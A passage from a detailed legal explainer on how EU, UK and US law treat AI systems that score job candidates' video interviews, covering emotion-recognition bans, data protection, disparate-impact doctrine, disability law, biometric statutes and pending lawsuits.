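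Products that analyse only transcripts avoid most of these arguments. They include Hirevue's scored interviews, although those score competencies. Emotify also falls outside the ban because it doesn't infer the candidate's own emotions.

### What high-risk status requires

The Act classifies evaluating job candidates as "high-risk", which means it is permitted under strict conditions. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) gives the example of software that scores applicants' written or spoken answers and ranks them to determine who gets an interview. This closely matches an asynchronous video interview. A footnote mentions systems that process video and audio and talk to the applicant through an avatar.

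The classification still applies when a recruiter makes the final decision, as long as the score appreciably influences it, for example by putting some candidates first. The Act exempts software that does only narrow or preparatory tasks, such as scheduling interviews, but never software that profiles people. Profiling includes the automated evaluation of someone's reliability or behaviour, so a conscientiousness score qualifies. Splitting a product into separate programs for transcribing, scoring and ranking doesn't avoid the classification, because the Commission would assess them as one system.

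An AI interviewer that asks questions but doesn't evaluate candidates, like the one in Jabarian and Henkel's experiment, is a harder case because its choice of follow-up questions affects what a recruiter learns about each candidate.

The guidelines are still a draft. Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor, reports that the consultation closed on 23 July 2026 and that the Commission promised a final version by the end of the year.

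BRCC's *When does AI become “high-risk”?* summarises the obligations as risk management, documentation, human oversight, monitoring and governance. The Act divides them between the vendor and the employer:

| Subject | Vendor | Employer |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | Identify and reduce risks throughout the product's life | Follow the instructions, monitor the system and report serious problems |
| Data | Train and test on suitable, representative data, and check for bias | Make sure that any data it supplies is relevant |
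| Records | Write technical documentation and build in automatic logs | Keep the logs for at least six months |
| Accuracy | Reach an appropriate level and state it in the instructions | Suspend use if the system appears to present a risk |
| Human oversight | Design the system so that a person can understand and override it | Assign people with the training and authority to do so |
| Openness | Explain the system's abilities and limits to employers | Tell candidates that it is using the system |
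| Approval | Assess compliance, add a CE mark and register the product | Register its use, if it is a public authority |

These duties address several weaknesses described in earlier sections. For example, HireVue's training data came mostly from North America, and a vendor would have to consider whether such data suits candidates in Poland or Portugal.

The rules are less demanding than the table may suggest. Vendors of recruitment software assess their own compliance, with no outside inspector. The Act also doesn't specify whether "accuracy" means agreement with human raters, agreement with other measures of the trait, or success in predicting job performance.

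### When the duties apply

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI entered into force on 27 July (Lewis Silkin, 2026). The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an official timeline updated in October 2026, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for recruitment systems, as does AKOS, the Slovenian regulator.

One reason for the delay was that the technical standards weren't ready. A vendor that follows an official standard is legally presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one relevant standard, on how vendors manage quality, and were still developing the rest.

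The Act's transitional provisions generally exempt systems already on the market before the new date from the high-risk duties, until the vendor significantly changes their design. An employer could therefore still be using an older personality model in 2028 without the protections in the table.

Data Protection Report (2026), a legal blog, notes that vendors and employers must already support AI literacy among staff who operate these systems. Since August 2026, vendors of AI interviewers have also had to ensure candidates know they are talking to a machine.

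Breaking the emotion ban can lead to a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, according to Pingen (2025). Authorities have been able to impose these fines since August 2025, but none appears to have announced one for inferring emotions in hiring.

The closest precedent is a 2022 case, from before the AI Act, in which the Hungarian data protection authority fined Budapest Bank 250 million forints for using AI to analyse recorded customer calls, including the emotions of callers and employees. The authority also ordered the bank to stop analysing emotions. It reasoned that employees needed separate consideration because of their subordinate position, and a similar argument later appeared in the AI Act. The case shows that a regulator can act against emotion recognition using data protection law alone.

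### What data protection law adds

The GDPR applies to every recording, transcript and trait score that relates to an identifiable candidate. An employer needs a legal basis for using this information, must tell candidates what it is doing and may not collect more than it needs.

EU and UK data protection law gives extra protection to special-category data, which includes data about health or ethnicity, as well as biometric data used to identify someone. Measurements of a candidate's smile used to score extraversion don't identify the candidate, so they usually wouldn't count as special-category biometric data. In the Budapest Bank case, the Hungarian data protection authority treated the voice data as ordinary personal data.

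A recording can reveal a stutter, facial paralysis or a deaf accent. In 2022, the Court of Justice ruled that information which indirectly reveals a sensitive fact can be special-category data. The ruling would clearly be relevant to software that inferred autism from an interview, but it is less certain how it applies to a personality score that merely tends to be lower for autistic people.

Employers can process special-category data with a person's explicit consent, but that consent must be freely given. A candidate who expects to be rejected for refusing has little free choice. Hirevue offers candidates a human rating instead, which makes their consent more convincing if choosing the human rating carries no penalty.

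Vendors also need sensitive data to check for bias, since they can't compare scores for deaf and hearing candidates without knowing who is deaf. The Digital Omnibus widened the legal basis for some of these checks, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that software makes without meaningful human involvement and that significantly affect someone. The law's introduction gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example. Such decisions are legal only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the result.

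Having a person sign off on the decision may not be enough to avoid these limits. In the SCHUFA case of 2023, a German credit agency argued that it only calculated scores and that banks made the decisions. The Court of Justice held that calculating a score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on that score. The same reasoning could apply if Maya's score is so low that the recruiter never watches her recording.

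The employer could argue that automation was necessary. European data protection authorities have accepted that this may be true when a company receives tens of thousands of applications. The argument is much weaker with 800 applications, especially if the software scores personality, which is only loosely connected with performance.

### Could a rejected candidate contest the score?

Suppose Maya receives a standard rejection email and suspects that software scored her badly. She can ask the employer for her data, and the employer normally has a month to reply. The reply should include her recording, transcript and scores. If Article 22 applies, she is also entitled to meaningful information about how the software produced its result.

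In February 2025, the Court of Justice clarified this requirement in Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a case about an Austrian customer who was refused a ten-euro-a-month phone contract after an automated credit check. The company must explain in plain terms which personal data it used and how, and a formula alone is not enough. It may be able to do this by showing how different data would have changed the result. If the company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which then decides what to disclose.

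A vendor could apply this to an interview by changing part of Maya's answer and scoring it again. It might find that her conscientiousness score would have risen from 3.1 to 3.6 if she had spoken for another 30 seconds. That would be useful to her, but it would cast doubt on the vendor's claim to measure character. Many employers could not produce such an explanation themselves. Privacy International tested two platforms and found that they gave even recruiters little or no explanation of how the software turned a CV into a number.

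Under Article 86 of the AI Act, people can also ask an employer to explain the role that a high-risk system played in a decision that significantly harmed them, even if a human was involved. This article is in a different chapter from the duties that the Omnibus postponed, so it is unclear whether candidates can use it before December 2027.

Proving that a score is wrong is harder than obtaining it. Transcription errors are the easiest to prove. If the software wrote "now typical" when Wei said "not typical", she can use the recording to show the error and ask for a correction and a new score. But a recording can't prove that Maya's conscientiousness is 4 and not 3, and her own questionnaire would be weak evidence because self-reports and observer ratings often disagree. Privacy International used identical CVs to test for consistency, but Maya can't make a similar comparison because she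 has only one score.

A human review might help her more than disputing the score. The reviewer could watch the recording and judge her answers afresh, although one recruiter's opinion is not very reliable either. The employer may also have filled the job by then.

If Maya suspects discrimination, she needs evidence about other candidates, which is hard to get. In 2012, the Court of Justice considered the case of Galina Meister, a Russian-born engineer whom a German company had twice rejected without an interview. It ruled that EU law gave her no right to know whether the company had hired someone else, but that a national court could take the company's refusal to disclose any information into account. A regulator or trade union that can examine many candidates' scores together can detect a biased system more easily than any one applicant can.

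### Britain

In October 2022 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, warned organisations about emotion analysis, including software that tracks gaze, facial movements, heartbeat and skin moisture. Stephen Bonner, then deputy commissioner, said that these technologies "may not work yet, or indeed ever", and that the ICO had yet to see any that met data protection requirements. The warning did not ban emotion analysis, but a British employer that uses it would have to defend it to the ICO.

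In November 2024, the ICO published the results of its audits of companies that supply AI tools for finding, screening and selecting candidates. It made almost 300 recommendations, and the companies accepted or partly accepted all of them. Some tools let recruiters filter out people with certain protected characteristics. Others guessed candidates' gender or ethnicity from details such as their names, and the ICO considered these guesses too inaccurate for monitoring bias. Some collected far more information than they needed and kept it indefinitely.

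The audits are good evidence that recruitment software often fell short of the law, but they didn't cover emotion detection in video interviews, so they include no official findings on tools that score a candidate's face or voice.

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 then relaxed Britain's version of Article 22. The new rules took effect in February 2026:

| | Before | Now |
|---|---|---|
| Solely automated decisions using ordinary data | Legal only with explicit consent, for a contract or under a specific law | Legal on most of the usual grounds, including the employer's legitimate interests |
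| Solely automated decisions using special-category data | Tightly restricted | Still tightly restricted |
| Candidate's protections | Human intervention and a chance to contest the decision | The same, plus information about the decision and a chance to respond |

An employer can now reject an applicant based on an automated trait score without the applicant's consent, as long as it has a legitimate reason and the decision uses no special-category data. It must also offer a way to challenge the decision. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved, so it probably still counts as solely automated when a recruiter simply accepts the software's shortlist.

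The ICO published advice for jobseekers on automated recruitment decisions in March 2026. Privacy International cites this advice to argue that a machine is now likely to assess an application before any person does, and that sometimes no person assesses it at all.

Britain's Equality Act 2010 also applies, whether a person or a program does the scoring. An employer that knows a candidate is disabled must make reasonable adjustments, such as accurate captions or a different form of interview. The employer may also have to justify a score that puts disabled people or an ethnic group at a disadvantage, which would be difficult if the evidence that the score predicts performance is weak.

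## United States rules and lawsuits

The United States has no federal statute on AI in hiring. A candidate who objects to a personality score has to rely on civil rights law written long before such software existed, or on state and local laws about biometric data, lie detectors and automated hiring. Most of these laws concern notice, consent or unequal outcomes, and they rarely address whether the score measures the trait it is named after.

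### Unequal outcomes under Title VII

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans employment discrimination based on race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. An employer can break it unintentionally by using a test that rejects one group much more often than another without a good enough reason, which lawyers call disparate impact.

The doctrine comes from Griggs v. Duke Power, a 1971 Supreme Court case about a power company that required a high-school diploma and two general tests for its better jobs. The requirements excluded far more Black workers than white workers, and the company had no evidence that they predicted job performance. Chief Justice Burger wrote for the Court that employers may use tests but may not give them controlling force unless they are "demonstrably a reasonable measure of job performance".

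Congress added the doctrine to the statute in 1991. A case now has up to three steps:

1. The candidate shows that a particular hiring practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
3. If the employer succeeds, the candidate can still win by identifying an alternative with less impact that would serve the employer as well, and that the employer refuses to adopt.

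The second step can apply to the cut-off as well as to the test. *Brief for the United States in Opposition*, by Waxman, Lee and colleagues, concerns a fitness test for transit police in Philadelphia. Recruits had to run 1.5 miles in 12 minutes, which excluded far more women than men. The appeals court ruled that the cut-off had to reflect the minimum ability needed to do the job, and the transit authority eventually won by persuading the courts that it did. An employer that invites only the top 20% of candidates because its recruiters have no time for more would find it harder to argue that its cut-off reflects minimum ability.

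### The four-fifths calculation

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII against private employers, generally treats a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate. This rule of thumb comes from the agency's *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978).

Suppose the 800 applicants for Maya's traineeship come from three groups, and the employer advances the 160 with the highest conscientiousness scores:

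| Group | Applicants | Advanced | Selection rate | Ratio to the highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 400 | 96 | 24% | 1.00 |
| Black | 240 | 36 | 15% | 0.63 |
| Asian | 160 | 28 | 17.5% | 0.73 |

Both ratios are below 0.8, but the evidence of a disparity is stronger for Black applicants than for Asian applicants. If the software treated everyone alike, a gap as wide as the one between Black and white applicants would occur by chance less than 1% of the time, and one as wide as the gap between Asian and white applicants about 9% of the time. Under the guidelines, a ratio below 0.8 may not count as adverse impact if the numbers are small and the difference is not statistically significant. A ratio above 0.8 can still count if the difference is both statistically and practically significant.

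In Connecticut v. Teal (1982), the Supreme Court ruled that an employer cannot excuse a screening test that disadvantages Black applicants by selecting more of them in the final round. Connecticut had used a written exam that Black candidates passed at 68% of the white rate, then promoted 22.9% of the Black candidates and 13.5% of the white ones. The Court rejected the state's defence because people who failed the exam never reached the later stage. The same reasoning applies to a video interview used as a first screen. The federal guidelines are more lenient than the Court, since under them agencies will usually not examine one stage if the whole process has no adverse impact.

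### What the employer then has to prove

Under the guidelines, an employer whose test has no adverse impact doesn't have to show that it works. Otherwise, the employer can choose among three kinds of study:

- A criterion study shows that scores correlate with important parts of job performance.
- A content study shows that the test is a representative sample of the job.
- A construct study shows that the test measures a characteristic that matters for success in the job.

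Only a construct study tests whether a "conscientiousness" score measures conscientiousness, and an employer can skip that study by showing that the score predicts job performance. The employer can't rely on a content study, because the guidelines don't allow that method for tests of traits, and they list personality as an example of a trait.

Under the guidelines, a criterion study should generally show a correlation that is statistically significant at the 5% level. Liff and colleagues reported five correlations between HireVue's competency scores and job performance. All five would meet this standard, but only for the jobs studied. There is no comparable evidence for personality scores from interviews.

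The guidelines also call for stronger evidence when an employer ranks candidates instead of setting a pass mark, if ranking has more adverse impact. Interview software usually produces a ranked list. As in the earlier cut-off example, the same scores can pass the four-fifths test with a lenient pass mark and fail it when the employer takes only the top tenth.

In May 2023 the EEOC published *Title VII and AI*, which explained how these requirements could apply to AI selection tools. The agency removed the document from its website in January 2025, but the statute did not change.

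### The federal retreat

On 9 June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises federal agencies on the law, published an opinion telling the EEOC that its guidelines on disparate impact are unconstitutional. The office argues that employers who fear liability for unequal results will hire by race to avoid it. It says disparate impact should serve only to expose intentional discrimination.

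The Justice Department's opinion would change each step of a disparate-impact case. The candidate would have to prove that a specific practice caused the gap between groups, and identify an equally effective alternative. The employer would only have to show that its practice rationally serves a valid business purpose. According to Sullivan & Cromwell's *DOJ Issues Opinion on Disparate-Impact Liability* (2026), the opinion treats aptitude tests, background checks and other neutral tools as presumptively job-related, and calls the requirement to validate them "atextual and onerous".

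A vendor could argue that a personality score is a similar tool. It would then need only a plausible explanation of why conscientious people make good trainees, and would not need evidence that its software can identify them. Candidates might find it easier to meet the requirement to identify an alternative. They could cite a method that HireVue's researchers tested successfully, which penalizes a model during training for gaps between groups. A candidate would still have to show that the method works for the tool that scored her.

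Law professors Pauline Kim and Olatunde Johnson reply that the opinion misdescribes how proof works in these cases and misreads the statute, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact* (2026). The three-step structure supports their first point, because an unequal result alone doesn't make an employer liable. The employer can still justify the test.

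The opinion doesn't bind courts or amend Title VII. People can still bring private claims and claims under state law (National Law Review, *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution*, 2026). On 17 September 2026, the attorneys general of 14 states announced in joint guidance that they would keep enforcing the disparate-impact doctrine, according to Mills's *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (2026).

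Federal enforcement, however, is disappearing. In September 2025 the EEOC told its staff to close complaints that rested only on disparate impact. In July 2026 OPM, the government's personnel office, removed the guidelines from its own hiring rules but kept the requirement that tests be job-related. By October the EEOC had asked the White House to review a proposal to withdraw the guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The agency's agenda projected a final rule in November that would take effect in January 2027, according to the National Law Review, but no final rule appears to have come out by early December.

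This means someone like Maya, rather than the government, would have to pay for a case. She would need other candidates' scores to show a disparate impact, and she can usually get them only after suing.

### Can a candidate sue the vendor?

Title VII mainly regulates employers, employment agencies and unions. Mobley v. Workday tests whether a software company can also be liable. Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled, sued Workday in 2023, alleging that its screening software discriminated against him on all three grounds (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). He had applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's platform. Some required a personality test, which he argues could reveal his anxiety and depression.

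In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin ruled that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent if they had delegated the job of rejecting candidates to its software. In May 2025, she allowed the age discrimination claim to proceed on behalf of other applicants over 40. In June 2026, she refused to dismiss most of the claims Workday was then challenging, which included disability discrimination and violations of California employment law (Sunil, 2026, *Workday to face lawsuit over hiring bias in AI-driven HR software*).

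Workday had argued that California's civil rights law did not cover the claims. According to Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says*, the judge called this argument "odd" at a hearing because it seemed to expose the company to the laws of every state and country where someone applied for a job. Her ruling allows California law to cover jobs elsewhere if the alleged discrimination came from Workday's operations in California. Hirevue is based in Utah, so that part of the ruling may not help someone suing it.

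These rulings decided only whether the case could go ahead. Mobley still has to prove that the software caused a disparate impact, and Workday denies that it did. Sellers (2026), in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, treats the June ruling as a warning to employers too, because they remain liable for the tools they buy.

A suit against a vendor can cover far more people than a suit against one employer. PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026) describes a Stanford study of more than four million applications to 150 employers that used the same hiring platform. The researchers estimated that about 40,000 more applications from qualified Black and Asian candidates would have advanced if the platform had recommended every racial group at the same rate. Spread evenly, that is fewer than 300 per employer,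 so the disparity might not be apparent in a single employer's records.

### Disability

The EEOC's guidelines on selection don't cover disability. The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) has its own rules, three of which apply to scored interviews.

The Americans with Disabilities Act bars medical examinations and questions about disability before a conditional job offer, though employers may ask whether an applicant can do the job. The leading case on personality tests is Karraker v. Rent-A-Center, from 2005. Rent-A-Center gave employees who wanted promotion 502 questions from the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, which psychologists also use to help diagnose mental illness. The company argued that it had scored the answers only for work-related traits. The appeals court ruled that the test was still a medical examination, because it was designed at least partly to reveal mental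 illness and could hurt the prospects of employees with a mental illness.

An ordinary Big Five questionnaire is probably legal under this rule, since the EEOC has long treated tests of traits such as honesty as non-medical. Scoring emotional stability from an interview carries more legal risk. In its complaint about the emotional intelligence test Emotify, the ACLU relies on the same rule and its California counterpart. No court has ruled on whether a test that resembles an autism assessment but has no diagnostic purpose is a medical examination.

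The ADA also requires reasonable accommodation during the application process, unless it would cause the employer undue hardship. Candidates usually have to ask for it, and someone who doesn't know that software will score her pauses has no reason to request an interview without it. The right therefore depends heavily on candidates being told about the software. The complaint against Intuit and HireVue includes an accommodation dispute over captions.

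The third rule is less well known but fits interview software closely. An employer must choose and give tests so that the results for a person with impaired sensory, manual or speaking skills reflect what the test "purports to measure", not the impairment. If Hirevue's software scores a man who stutters as poor at teamwork because it mistranscribed him, the result reflects his stutter. He wouldn't need to show that people who stutter do worse as a group. The rule doesn't apply to tests meant to measure the impaired skill, so an employer could still test speech for a job that requires it.

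### Recordings and biometric data

Illinois passed the first state law on AI in video interviews, in force since January 2020. Before the interview, the employer must tell applicants that AI may analyse their video, explain how the AI works and what general types of characteristics it uses, and obtain their consent. The employer may share the video only with people whose expertise or technology is needed to evaluate the applicant, and must delete it within 30 days of an applicant's request. Since 2022, employers that rely only on AI to decide who gets an in-person interview have had to report the race and ethnicity of those who advance and those who don't.

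An employer could comply with the law while using a worthless score, as long as the employer describes the software and the applicant agrees. The law sets no penalty for violations and doesn't require employers to offer another kind of interview to applicants who refuse.

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act requires a company to get a written release before it collects a voiceprint or a scan of someone's face geometry. People can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, without proving any other harm. For 10,000 applicants, that comes to between $10 million and $50 million. The potential total was higher after the state's supreme court ruled in 2023 that every scan was a separate violation, but lawmakers limited damages to one award per person in August 2024.

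Job applicants sued HireVue under this act in 2022, alleging that its software had scanned their faces during interviews without the required consent. A federal judge allowed much of the case to proceed in February 2024. HireVue had already removed facial analysis from new assessments, but it could still be liable for earlier scans because the act allows five years to sue. Companies whose software scores only a transcript face much less legal risk under the act. A signed release would also have protected HireVue, even if its facial measurements were poor predictors.

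Since October 2020, employers in Maryland have needed an applicant's signed waiver before using facial recognition to create a template of the applicant's face during an interview. The law defines facial recognition as technology that recognises or persistently tracks people. It may therefore not cover a program that measures smiles without recognising or tracking anyone, although the measurements would still affect the applicant's score.

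### Lie detection

Massachusetts bans employers from giving applicants lie-detector tests and requires job applications to include a notice of the ban. Its definition of these tests covers the polygraph and any other device or written examination used to detect deception, verify truthfulness or give a "diagnostic opinion" about someone's honesty.

Brendan Baker, who had applied for a job at CVS, sued the company under this law in a proposed class action in 2023. He alleged that CVS had him record a HireVue interview with questions about integrity, and that software analysed his facial expressions, eye contact and voice to judge his honesty and other qualities. In February 2024, a federal judge refused to dismiss the case. The parties later settled, so no court decided whether the interview was a lie-detector test.

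Under the Massachusetts law, an employer can't defend the use of a lie detector by proving that it works, because accurate lie detectors are also illegal. The vendor's description of its product becomes evidence against the employer, so a score sold as "honesty-humility" would carry more legal risk than the same score sold as "agreeableness".

The federal Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 also covers voice-stress analysers and similar devices used to judge someone's honesty. It doesn't cover paper questionnaires, so an employer is more likely to violate it by using software that scores honesty from the voice than by using software that reads a transcript.

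### Misleading claims and credit reports

In a November 2019 complaint to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), EPIC accused HireVue of unfair and deceptive practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. It is unfair if it causes substantial harm that people can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by its benefits. EPIC's unfairness argument suits job interviews well, since applicants can avoid the software only by giving up on the job or finding an employer that offers an alternative.

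The FTC appears never to have announced a case against HireVue, but it has acted against other AI companies for claims they couldn't support. In December 2024 it accused IntelliVision of claiming without adequate evidence that its facial recognition software was free of gender and racial bias. In 2025 it took action against Workado, which had advertised a detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the FTC, the detector was only 53% accurate in independent tests on general text.

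The same reasoning could apply to a vendor that advertises "90% accuracy" at measuring personality. The FTC could ask what the percentage means and what evidence supports it, even if the software treats every group alike. But applicants can't sue under the FTC Act, so enforcement depends on which cases the agency chooses to pursue.

Kistler v. Eightfold AI, filed in a California court in January 2026, relies on the Fair Credit Reporting Act. Eightfold scores how likely applicants are to suit a job. The plaintiffs argue that these scores are consumer reports, like the background checks employers buy, and that Eightfold compiles them from sources including social media without telling applicants. Eightfold denies scraping social media. Mills describes the claim as procedural because the plaintiffs don't have to show discrimination.

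If they win, employers would have to get written permission before buying such a score and give the applicant a copy before rejecting her because of it. She could dispute errors, and the vendor would have to follow reasonable procedures "to assure maximum possible accuracy".

Interview scores could fall under the same law, since it covers information about a person's "character" and "personal characteristics". But the law exempts reports based only on the reporting company's own dealings with the person. A vendor that scores only the interview it recorded could claim that exemption, while one that adds LinkedIn data would have more difficulty. In October 2024 the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said the law could cover algorithmic scores of workers, but it withdrew that guidance in May 2025.

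### Rules written for hiring software

New York City has enforced a law on automated hiring tools since July 2023. Employers must have an independent auditor check a tool for bias every year, publish a summary of the results and give candidates ten business days' notice.

For a tool that produces scores, the auditor finds the share of each group that scored above the median, then divides it by the share in the group that did best. This makes most tools look fairer than they are in use, because few employers advance half of their applicants. If the average scores of two equally large groups differ by 0.3 standard deviations, the published ratio would be about 0.79, but an employer that advanced the top tenth would have a ratio of about 0.59. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a result of 0.5 and keep using the tool. Auditors don't have to check whether the scores differ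 by disability or age, or whether they predict anything.

Compliance has been poor. In 2024, Lucas Wright and colleagues searched the websites of 391 employers and found that 18 had posted audit results and 13 had posted notices to candidates. Some of the others may not have used a covered tool, because the city's rules apply only if the score outweighs every other factor or can overrule a human decision. Employers judge for themselves whether it does. In December 2025, the state comptroller reported that the city had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible violations among the same companies. According to Mills, the city began investigating on its own initiative in January 2026 and has since issued its first substantial fines, which can reach $1,500 per violation per day.

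California instead applied its existing discrimination law to automated systems. Its regulations, in force since October 2025, cover, for example, the analysis of facial expressions, word choice and voice in online interviews. They don't ban such analysis, but they state that tools that analyse an applicant's tone of voice or facial expressions may discriminate by race, national origin, gender or disability, and that an employer may have to offer an accommodation. Employers must keep the data from these systems for four years, which should help candidates who sue. A court can consider whether and how well the employer tested for bias, and how it responded to the results.

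California's employment regulations have also long used the 1978 federal guidelines as their standard for tests, so employers there may still have to validate tests that have an adverse impact even if the EEOC withdraws the guidelines.

An amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act took effect in January 2026. It bars employers from using AI in hiring if it has a discriminatory effect, even an unintended one, and from using ZIP codes as a stand-in for race or another protected characteristic. Employers must also tell people when they use AI for these decisions. Unlike the state's video interview law, the amendment covers text chats and games as well as recordings.

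Colorado's 2024 act was the most ambitious. It would have required vendors and employers to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Employers would also have had to assess a tool's effects every year and give rejected candidates the reasons for the decision, a chance to correct wrong data and, where feasible, a human review. Lawmakers postponed the start from February to June 2026 to reconsider the act, so the duties that apply now may differ from those in the original text.

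### Which laws test the score itself

The table compares what each route examines. The last column concerns evidence that a score reflects the trait or skill it is named after.

| Route | What it examines | Does anyone have to show that the score measures what it claims? |
|---|---|---|
| Title VII, and state discrimination law in California and Illinois | Unequal outcomes, then links to the job | Not necessarily, since evidence that the score predicts performance can be enough |
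| ADA ban on early medical examinations | Whether the test is medical or asks about disability | No |
| ADA rule on giving tests | Whether an impairment distorted the result | Yes, for people with impaired sensory, manual or speaking skills |
| Illinois video and biometric laws, Maryland's waiver | Notice and consent | No |
| Massachusetts lie-detector law | Whether the test is used to judge honesty | No |
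| FTC Act | Whether the vendor's claims are misleading or its practices unfair | Yes, if the vendor makes that claim |
| Fair Credit Reporting Act | Permission, disclosure and accuracy | Possibly, but untested for personality scores |
| New York City's audit law | Notice and differences by sex and race | No |

A vendor could therefore satisfy much of American law with software that assigns random scores. Random scores would produce no systematic gap between large groups, so the software would pass New York's audit and give candidates little basis for a disparate-impact claim. The software wouldn't need to scan faces, and applicants could consent to it in writing. The FTC could still object if the vendor called the scores a measure of personality. A useful personality score could carry more legal risk than a random one, because real group differences or biased ratings in its training data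 could produce a gap that the employer would have to justify.
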